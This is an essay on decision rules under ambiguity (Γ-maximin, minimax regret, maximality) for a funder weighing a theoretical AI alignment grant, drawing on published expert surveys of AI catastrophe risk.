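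Individual estimates go much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, and three mathematics professors at Chalmers University answered 60% to 80%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and that a third group thought too little is known to give an estimate.

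### What the questions asked

These people were estimating different outcomes. A catastrophe as the Forecasting Research Institute defined it could leave 85% of humanity alive and in charge, while AI Impacts asked its respondents about extinction or something comparably permanent. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute obscured this difference when he told TVW, in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

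The probability also depends on the time horizon. IBTimes Australia reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%. If nearly all the risk falls in the first few years of very capable AI, the chance by 2100 might be barely above 10%.

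Wording alone can change the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who reported AI Impacts' earlier results, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

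*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a more extreme case from a 2023 survey by the same institute. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed rare events for comparison, such as a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who would give either answer depending on the question do not have a settled probability for a survey to measure.

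Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes this partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are probably already worried. AI Impacts' sample, in turn, probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample is drawn from.

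The funder needs the probability of catastrophe if her agenda goes unfunded, with everyone else's efforts included. A figure like Williams's, which assumes no regulation and no slowdown, is therefore too high for her purpose unless she is sure that neither will happen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), the broadest of the recent studies, is even harder to use. It reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories. But the risks range from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, so most of these outcomes can't be the single catastrophe to which the funder assigns the loss L.

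### From a spread of opinions to a credal set

The funder may not find the lowest and highest answers in a survey reasonable enough to use as p_lo and p_hi. The highest might be 70%, typed by a respondent after a few seconds' thought. She doesn't have to include that number in her credal set, and if she does, that one answer may determine whether she makes the grant.

The spread can also be too narrow. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which the funder misses if it collects only their middle estimates. For a yes-or-no event such as a catastrophe, a single percentage also doesn't show how firmly the expert holds it. Two experts may both answer 10%, even if one would defend that figure and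 the other would find anything from 1% to 40% reasonable.

Even if every AI researcher in the world answered AI Impacts' question and the group knew the median opinion exactly, the hazard would be as ambiguous as before. Researchers also read the same papers and talk to one another, so a thousand similar answers may reflect far fewer than a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

One simple method is to trim extreme answers. If the funder sets aside roughly the highest quarter of AI Impacts' answers, p_hi is about 0.25. If she keeps the answers from the professors at Chalmers, p_hi is 0.80. The data don't determine where to cut, so she needs some reason to think the answers she drops are unreasonable and not merely unusual.

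She could instead build the range from the reasons behind the estimates. Suppose she accepts the median expert's figures of 0.02 for slow AI progress and 0.10 for rapid progress, and lets *r* be the probability of rapid progress. Ignoring intermediate scenarios, her hazard is

$$p = 0.02(1-r) + 0.10r.$$

If she has no idea about *r*, the hazard ranges from 0.02 to 0.10. If she thinks *r* must lie between 0.2 and 0.7, the hazard ranges from 0.036 to 0.076. This second range is too narrow because the two conditional figures are surely in doubt as well, but she can replace each with a range and repeat the calculation. The advantage is that she and her advisers now disagree about something they can discuss, such as how quickly AI is improving, rather than about which survey respondents to ignore.

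This method also shows when hazard and efficacy are linked. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. It probably leaves theorists less time too. Suppose the agenda's efficacy is 0.01 if progress is slow and 0.001 if it is rapid (illustrative figures, like all the efficacies here). The agenda then gains 0.2 units in the safer world and 0.1 in the more dangerous one. It is no longer a hedge, because it does less good where the hazard is higher. Under Γ-maximin, it scores 0.1 above doing nothing in either framing. A funder could miss this by treating every combination of hazard and efficacy as reasonable.

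### Catastrophes that nobody has described

All these estimates assume that people know roughly what they are estimating, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that analysts of frontier AI cannot list the events they want to assign probabilities to, and tend to imagine only the sort of disaster that has happened before. Regulators assessing a new drug, by contrast, know what liver damage is and need only find out how often the drug causes it.

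Their remedy borrows from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of explosive all specified, although no such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write AI scenarios in that sort of detail and a separate group of underwriters to estimate their probabilities and costs. The two groups would repeat the process regularly, so that more and more possible catastrophes move from the unimagined to the imagined. In the simplest version of their model, the total loss by time *t* is

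$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i,$$

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and Z<sub>i</sub> is the loss from each. Nobody can give a distribution for Z without some idea of what could go wrong, and the scenarios are meant to supply one.

The output is a probability distribution, but a funder could use the same exercise to build a credal set. Suppose the underwriters agree that three mutually exclusive scenarios have probabilities of at least 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The hazard is then at least 0.02, since scenarios that nobody has thought of can only add to it. For the same reason, the list gives no upper limit. This makes the exercise more useful in the difference framing, where a Γ-maximin funder needs p_lo, than in the world framing, where she needs p_hi. Carpenter and colleagues expect that spelling out an implausible story will stop people from giving it too much weight, so the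 exercise may still lower p_hi indirectly.

### The break-even efficacy

In the world framing, the Γ-maximin funder makes the grant when s_lo is above b/(p_hi L). With the running values of b and L, this threshold is 0.0003/p_hi. The table applies this formula to several of the published hazards. Only the hazards come from surveys, and the calculation ignores that respondents had different catastrophes in mind.

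| Source of the highest hazard | p_hi | s_lo must exceed | Verdict if s_lo is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | 0.02 | 0.015 | Refuse |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 0.10 | 0.003 | Refuse |
| AI Impacts, without the highest quarter | 0.25 | 0.0012 | Refuse |
| Running example | 0.40 | 0.00075 | Fund |
| Highest Nordic answer | 0.80 | 0.000375 | Fund |

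The hazard can therefore change the funder's decision, and the first two surveys support the running example's p_hi of 0.40 only if their more extreme answers are included. But since p_hi cannot exceed 1, the required efficacy never falls below 0.0003. The funder's two original advisers disagreed over whether efficacy was one in ten thousand or one in a hundred. If s_lo is one in ten thousand, she refuses the grant even if she is certain that a catastrophe is coming. If s_lo is one in a hundred, she makes the grant at any p_hi above 0.03, which includes the median answers to AI Impacts and to the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario.

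The running model also sets a high bar for the agenda. Its sure alternative is worth as much as cutting the probability of catastrophe by 0.0003, which is an enormous benefit for one grant. For a rough but more realistic scale, suppose that $1 million would save 200 lives through a malaria charity, at $5,000 each, and that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The ratio of *b* to L is then 0.000000025. With a p_hi of 0.10, the world-framed pessimist funds the agenda if its efficacy is certain to be above one in four million. With a p_lo of 0.02, the difference-framed pessimist needs it to be certain to be above one in 800,000. Counting future generations as part of the loss lowers both thresholds further.

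On these numbers, the framing changes the verdict only when s_lo lies within a narrow band whose upper end is five times its lower end. But it's hard to see what evidence could show that an agenda's chance of averting a catastrophe is above one in a million rather than only one in ten million, so a funder may have no way to tell which side of the band s_lo is on.

### What anyone knows about efficacy

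There seems to be no survey in which researchers estimate the probability that a named theoretical agenda, such as Kosoy's or the Alignment Research Center's, would avert a catastrophe. AI Impacts found that 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, but someone could want that whether they thought its chance of success was one in ten or one in a million. Arb's review gives no odds of success, and Rethink Priorities' models of existential-risk projects rely on many guessed inputs.

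The closest thing to a published efficacy comes from Greaves and MacAskill's defence of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. They estimated in 2021 that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the effect were proportional to the money, a $1 million grant would have an efficacy of one in 100,000, which is 40 times what the world-framed pessimist needed in the malaria comparison. But the estimate covers well-chosen spending as a whole, so the funder can't use it as the lowest reasonable figure for a particular theory, which might turn out to be a bad choice.

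### How funders justify long shots

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, set out its approach in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". It expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as a venture capitalist does, and said it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety.

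Funding many agendas is a good way to handle risk but a poor way to handle ambiguity. If 300 agendas each had a known and independent chance of one in a hundred, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 95%. But if the true chance might be one in ten thousand for all of them, the probability of any success might be only 3%. Making more grants doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the doubt is about an assumption the agendas share, such as whether theory can produce useful results about large neural networks. Γ-maximin would evaluate the whole portfolio using the 3% probability.

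Venture capitalists can also count their successes, whereas an alignment funder probably can't, so she may learn little about her success rate even after many grants.

Britain's public funders have made similar bets. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million, and the law that set up the agency lets it give particular weight to the potential for large benefits when research has a high risk of failure. A funder who applied that principle to ambiguity as well as risk would have a low α. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Neither funder seems to have published the probability that its research would avert a catastrophe, or an efficacy below which it would stop funding the work. They may well be right to fund it, but outsiders can't check their reasoning against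 either rule.

### Grounds for a positive lower limit

The pessimist always refuses unless s_lo is positive. The funder could defend a positive s_lo by breaking the efficacy into steps and assessing the evidence for each. These numbers are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can solve the theoretical problem | 0.05 | 0.2 |
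| They solve it in time | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The theory applies to the systems that matter | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Developers use it, and that averts the catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Efficacy | 0.0002 | 0.03 |

No step is uncertain by more than a factor of five, yet the highest efficacy is 150 times the lowest. The lowest is below 0.0003, so in the running model the pessimist would refuse at any hazard. Her figure may be too low if the steps can't all be at their lowest together, or if the research could help in ways the table leaves out, such as by training people who go on to do something else. It may also be too high, since another donor might have paid for the same work.

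Partial results are the most direct evidence, but each one is usually evidence about a single step. A new theorem makes it more likely that researchers can solve the problem. It provides little evidence about whether the theory describes a real neural network, and none about whether a company under time pressure would use it.

Past long shots in research are a limited guide to these probabilities. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 after decades of public spending on detectors that many had doubted would work. But David Hilbert's programme to prove the consistency of mathematics could not succeed in the form he wanted, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, though it led to ideas that helped found computer science. To estimate a success rate from such cases, someone would have to count the forgotten long shots too. Even a good count would mostly help estimate the probability of the first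 step, because few of those programmes had to finish before a disaster.

The newest argument is that AI systems may do much of the research. OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts on AI progress in mathematics on 6 October 2026, and theoretical alignment agendas consist largely of mathematics. If such systems raised the lowest chance of finishing in time from 0.2 to 0.8, s_lo would rise to 0.0008, and the world-framed pessimist would make the grant at any p_hi above 0.375. Rapid AI progress might then help the theorists in the scenario where the hazard is highest, which would make the agenda a hedge again. But the same systems could also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and proving theorems faster would not help an agenda whose assumptions are wrong.

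For that reason, the funder may learn more from a test on a real system than from another proof. If a theory's predictions held for a small trained network, and that raised the lowest figure for the third step from 0.1 to 0.5, s_lo would rise from 0.0002 to 0.001. She would then fund the agenda at any p_hi above 0.3.

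## Do other decision rules avoid the dependence on framing?

A decision rule gives the same verdict in the difference and world framings if it compares two options only by the difference in their expected values under each probability function. For the agenda and the sure alternative, that difference is psL − b in both framings, because the −pL term in both world-framed values cancels. Γ-maximin can give different verdicts in the two framings because it finds each option's lowest expected value before comparing them.

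With the usual illustrative ranges, 0.02 to 0.40 for the hazard and 0.001 to 0.01 for the efficacy, the agenda's advantage over the sure alternative runs from −0.28 to 3.7. Three well-known rules depend only on this advantage, so each gives the same result in both framings.

| Rule | What the funder compares | Agenda | Sure alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoints | Expected gain | 1.155 | 0.3 | Fund |
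| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 0.28 | 3.7 | Fund |
| Maximality | Does the other option win under every probability function? | No | No | Either |

### A single probability

A funder who uses a single probability function, such as the one at the midpoints of her ranges, always gets an answer, but that answer may depend on a choice she can't defend. The midpoints are right if she considers every value in each range equally likely and the two quantities unrelated. If she spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude instead, the expected gain falls to about 0.50. If she thinks only the ends of each range are possible and gives each higher end a 20% chance, the expected gain falls to 0.27 and she refuses the grant, but at 25% she would make it.

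Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that a precise prior which is neutral on one question creates strong beliefs about others. Their example is a coin of unknown bias. They say that someone who gives each of 1,000 tosses a 50% chance of heads will be almost certain that about 500 land heads. That follows only if she treats the tosses as independent. If she considers every bias equally likely, each toss still has a 50% chance of heads, but every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. A weaker form of the complaint still holds, since someone who considers every bias equally likely does not consider, say, every order of magnitude of the bias equally likely.

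The same paper also gives a reason to accept the arbitrariness. In simulations, players bet on a coin 1,000 times, seeing four more tosses before each bet. The player who began with the flat prior over biases and maximised expected value did at least as well as every rival examined so far, and better than players who used sets of probabilities. But repeated tosses quickly correct a bad prior, whereas the funder has only one decision to make and may never find out whether she was right.

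The funder can also be suspicious of an agenda without being averse to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. At a racetrack or a used-car lot, whoever offers the bet may know more than they do or be able to change the odds. Grant applicants usually know their agenda's weak points better than the funder does. If that worries her, she can lower the probability she assigns to the agenda's success.

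### Minimax regret

An option's regret under a probability function is the highest expected value among the available options minus its own. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the funder backs the agenda and both the hazard and the efficacy are at their lowest, she gets an expected value of 0.02 instead of 0.3, a regret of 0.28. If she takes the sure alternative and both are at their highest, she gets 0.3 instead of 4.0, a regret of 3.7.

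Savage's original 1951 rule compared outcomes rather than expected values. Under that rule, the agenda's largest regret is 0.3 and the sure alternative's is 999.7, so she would fund any agenda with even the slightest chance of working. The rule is as crude as plain maximin, but it is biased towards speculative research rather than against it.

When only these two options are available, the expected-value version favours the agenda if

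$$(p_{lo}\,s_{lo} + p_{hi}\,s_{hi})L > 2b.$$

This is also the condition for α-maxmin in the difference framing at α = 0.5. Minimax regret therefore depends only on the extremes, and for a long shot the optimistic extreme outweighs the pessimistic one. If the lowest efficacy were zero, the funder would still make the grant. If it were −0.001, so that the research might add to the danger, her largest regret from funding would be 0.7, still far below the 3.7 from not funding. A Γ-maximin funder refuses in both cases, whichever framing she uses. Under minimax regret, one pessimistic adviser no longer has a veto, but one very optimistic adviser can get the agenda funded.

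The rule's recommendation can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Suppose the funder could instead help hospitals adopt AI, which would be worth 3.9 units at a hazard of 0.02, falling steadily to zero at 0.40.

| | Gain if hazard and efficacy are lowest | Gain if both are highest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.02 | 4.0 | 3.88 |
| Sure alternative | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Hospital scheme | 3.9 | 0 | 4.0 |

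She now chooses the sure alternative. If the hospital scheme is no longer available, she switches back to the agenda, although she was never going to fund the scheme and has learned nothing new about the research.

Most decision theorists count this as a serious fault, but Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on context, and so may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. His argument has some merit, since how badly a choice could turn out relative to the alternatives depends on what the alternatives are. Still, a foundation would find it awkward to tell the researchers that they lost their grant because it had considered a hospital project that it also rejected.

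### Maximality

Maximality permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability function in the credal set. The agenda is better than the sure alternative under some of the funder's probability functions and worse under others, so she may choose either. She is not permitted to leave the money unspent, because the sure alternative is better by 0.3 under all of her probability functions.

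In the difference framing, the agenda's lowest gain exceeds *b* exactly when its gain exceeds *b* under every probability function in the credal set. A Γ-maximin funder comparing the agenda with a sure alternative therefore makes the grant only when every function favours it. If the functions disagree, she refuses, whereas maximality permits either choice. In the world framing, she may fund the agenda despite the disagreement, as she does with the ranges above.

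Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note that Γ-maximin and maximality both reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability in a closed set. α-maxmin does too, because the better option then has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum. The framing can therefore change a funder's decision only when maximality permits either choice.

Unfortunately, those cases are very common. If the lowest efficacy is 0.001, maximality requires the grant only when the lowest hazard is above 0.3. *Summary*, a forum post on Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness*, compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for about $5,000, with Make-A-Wish, which grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. Saving lives may change population size and politics, with unknown effects on the far future. If those effects are bad enough in expectation under some reasonable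 probability function, maximality permits a donor to prefer Make-A-Wish.

In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell takes this as a reason to reject the wide credal set that leads to it. He would weight each probability function and maximise expected value across them. Another commenter answers that the weights may be as arbitrary as the single prior they replace. Mogensen himself is inclined to reject the conclusion, and suspects that maximality gives too much influence to the probability functions on which the side effects are bad.

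Maximality can permit an option that isn't best under any probability function. The funder's sure alternative is an example. Under every probability function, either the long shot for hard alignment or the incremental agenda for easy alignment beats it, but neither agenda beats it under all of them, so maximality permits it. A stricter rule, Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one probability function, so it excludes the sure alternative. If the funder can divide the money, maximality also excludes it, because the 20–80 split between the two agendas beats it under either hypothesis.

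The forum post also describes a problem that Adam Elga raised. Suppose the probability of some proposition lies anywhere between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if the proposition is false and costs $10 if it is true, and another pays $15 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5, but maximality permits someone offered the bets in sequence to decline both. According to the post, Γ-maximin doesn't have this problem. This is true if the person plans ahead and scores her total winnings. If she scores each bet separately by its own gain or loss, the bets' lowest expected values are −$5 and −$7.50, so Γ-maximin requires her to decline both.

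### Paying for a pilot

Many funders can start with a small grant and decide later whether to make a large one. Suppose the hazard is known to be 0.1, so that the framing makes no difference. The agenda is either promising, with a gain of 1.0, or unpromising, with a gain of 0.1. The funder's evidence supports a probability of at least 0.1 that it is promising. Under Γ-maximin, the full grant scores

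$$0.1(1.0) + 0.9(0.1) = 0.19,$$

and she refuses it in favour of the sure 0.3. A pilot that reveals which kind of agenda it is would let her fund a promising one and otherwise take the sure alternative. Before its cost, the pilot scores

$$0.1(1.0) + 0.9(0.3) = 0.37.$$

She therefore accepts the pilot if it costs less than 0.07 units. The funder who would pay nothing for a pilot had a credal set that included certainty that the efficacy was low. If the lowest reasonable probability of promise is π, a funder who would otherwise refuse will pay up to 0.7π, so the pilot has some value to her even when π is small, as long as it is above zero.

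For α-maxmin, suppose the probability of promise is at most 0.5. At α = 0.75, the funder acts as if this probability were 0.2. She refuses the full grant, which scores 0.28, but would pay up to 0.14 for the pilot. At α = 0.5, she acts as if the probability were 0.3 and would make the full grant, which scores 0.37. She would still pay up to 0.14 for the pilot, but now to avoid wasting money on an unpromising agenda.

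Raising α makes the pilot more attractive compared with the full grant and less attractive compared with the sure alternative. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* finds the same pattern when doctors are unsure whether a treatment works. Ambiguity aversion makes them more inclined to test patients they would otherwise treat without testing, and less inclined to test patients they would otherwise leave untreated.

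If the hazard is also ambiguous, a pilot that measures only the efficacy can lose its value, because its result may no longer affect the decision. With a hazard of 0.02 to 0.40, a world-framed Γ-maximin funder would make the full grant whatever the pilot found, since even an unpromising agenda gains 0.4 at the highest hazard. A difference-framed funder would refuse the grant regardless of the result, since even a promising agenda gains only 0.2 at the lowest hazard.

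### When free information makes things worse

For someone with a single probability function, free evidence is never a bad thing on average. I. J. Good's proof of this in 1967 rests on a simple inequality. If E<sub>k</sub> stands for each thing she might learn, then

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\max_a E_P(a \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,E_P(a \mid E_k).$$

On the left, she chooses the best option after each piece of evidence. On the right, she has to choose a single option for all cases.

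*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that this fails for Γ-maximin. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 and a Γ-maximin agent takes it. If she first learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening that philosophers call "dilation". The bet's lowest expected value is now −1, so she declines it and gets nothing. Knowing this in advance, she would pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

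A research funder could face something similar. Suppose developers are equally likely to adopt either of two AI architectures, and the agenda is promising for exactly one of them, but nobody has any idea which. The agenda then has a one-half chance of suiting the architecture they adopt, so with the gains from the pilot example it is worth 0.55 and the funder backs it. Suppose instead that the developers will announce their choice before she signs. Whichever architecture they name, the probability that the agenda suits it runs from 0 to 1, so its lowest expected gain is 0.1 and she takes the sure 0.3. She would therefore give up as much as 0.25 in gain to sign before the announcement. Under α-maxmin, she has this preference only if α is above about 0.78. Below that, she funds the agenda after either announcement, so the news does no harm.

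A funder who doesn't foresee her change of mind does even worse. Suppose she pays 0.05 to reserve the researchers' time, hears the announcement and then takes the sure alternative. She ends up with 0.25 in every state, when she could have had 0.3 by taking the sure alternative at the start.

The trouble arises because Γ-maximin gives up the independence axiom so that people can value hedges. Bradley and Steele present a 1988 argument by Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose a person prefers A to B, but prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C. If she learns before choosing that the gamble will not give her C, she will choose A. If she chooses without knowing, she will choose the gamble with B. She will therefore pay a little to avoid finding out before she chooses.

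### Sticking to a plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the funder would let sunk costs sway her if she carried out her original plan. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red and yellow in unknown proportions. A ball is drawn, and a player learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on black or red for a prize of 10. Beforehand, she can pay a fee to also win 10 if the ball is yellow.

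If the fee is 3, a Γ-maximin player pays it and plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. If the fee is 4, she keeps her money and plans to bet on black, which has a known chance of one third. Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she sticks to her plan, she bets on red if she paid the fee and on black if she didn't, even though she can't recover the fee and the chances are the same in both cases. If she decides again, she bets on black in both cases, which reverses the plan she paid for.

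Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed a way of updating under which the player sticks to her plan. She discards the probability functions that would lead her to abandon it, which here are those that initially gave red a probability of less than one sixth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that her beliefs about the ball would then depend on her plan as well as on the facts.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to a player who pays to avoid information. They say that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes can't reason herself out of an addiction, but someone who fears her own future caution can change how she models her uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such choices result from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. His defence is more convincing for a foundation than for a person. Bradley and Steele treat a credal set as a committee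 whose members each have a single probability function. Every member would welcome free evidence if she alone decided how to use it, but none of them controls the committee's later vote. Similarly, a foundation's board has a reason to commit its money early if it expects inconclusive evidence to scare it off.

### Restricting the credal set

Another answer is to restrict which credal sets a person may use. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that someone who follows Γ-maximin at every stage avoids ever reversing her plans if and only if she updates each probability function by Bayes' rule and her credal set is "rectangular". A rectangular set contains every combination of one member's probability for what she will learn next with any member's probability for what follows from it.

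The credal set in the pilot example already passes this test, because the pilot resolves all the ambiguity. The set in the architecture example fails because the funder thinks the agenda might be unpromising for each architecture separately, and a rectangular set must then include a probability function on which it is unpromising for both. With that function included, the agenda's lowest gain is 0.1 even before the announcement, so she consistently refuses it both before and after.

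She achieves this by ignoring her knowledge that the agenda suits one of the architectures. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn example, the smallest rectangular set for learning whether the ball is yellow would include probabilities for black as low as one ninth, although the player knows that a third of the balls are black. Epstein and Schneider themselves acknowledge that dynamic consistency "may be limiting". Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever information a person gets, not only to the kinds that suit the theory.

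Even a dynamically consistent funder may not want the news. If she enlarges her credal set only because an announcement is coming, she still judges herself better off without the announcement, since the agenda is then worth 0.55. Li (2015) proves more generally that a dynamically consistent person is averse to partial information exactly when her preferences satisfy event complementarity, a property closely related to ambiguity aversion in the popular models.

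Results about medical tests conflict for a similar reason. According to the article on medical thresholds, Arthur Snow found that ambiguity-averse people always value information that reduces ambiguity, while Michael Hoy and colleagues used ambiguity aversion to explain why so few people take genetic tests. Snow's patients dislike uncertainty about the right probability, which a good test reduces, while Hoy's dislike uncertainty about the test result, which the test creates. The architecture announcement harms even a funder who shares the attitude of Snow's patients, because it leaves her less sure of the probability that matters.

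### Free evidence under the other rules

By Good's theorem, a funder who uses a single probability never expects to do worse by hearing the announcement before she decides. A funder who uses minimax regret also keeps to her plan after the announcement, because her largest regret is 0.2 if she funds the agenda and 0.7 if she doesn't, whichever architecture the developers name. But her plans can change if she loses an option. If the hospital scheme closes to new donors before she decides, she switches from the sure alternative to the agenda.

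Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires anyone to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits paying to avoid it. After the announcement, maximality lets the funder either back the agenda or not, and she can't be sure beforehand which she will do. Under a probability function on which the agenda certainly suits the first architecture, hearing the news is worth 0.65 if she then chooses well and 0.20 if she chooses badly, while signing at once is worth 0.55. Neither course is clearly better, so she may hear the news or pay a little to avoid it. Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can improve on this.
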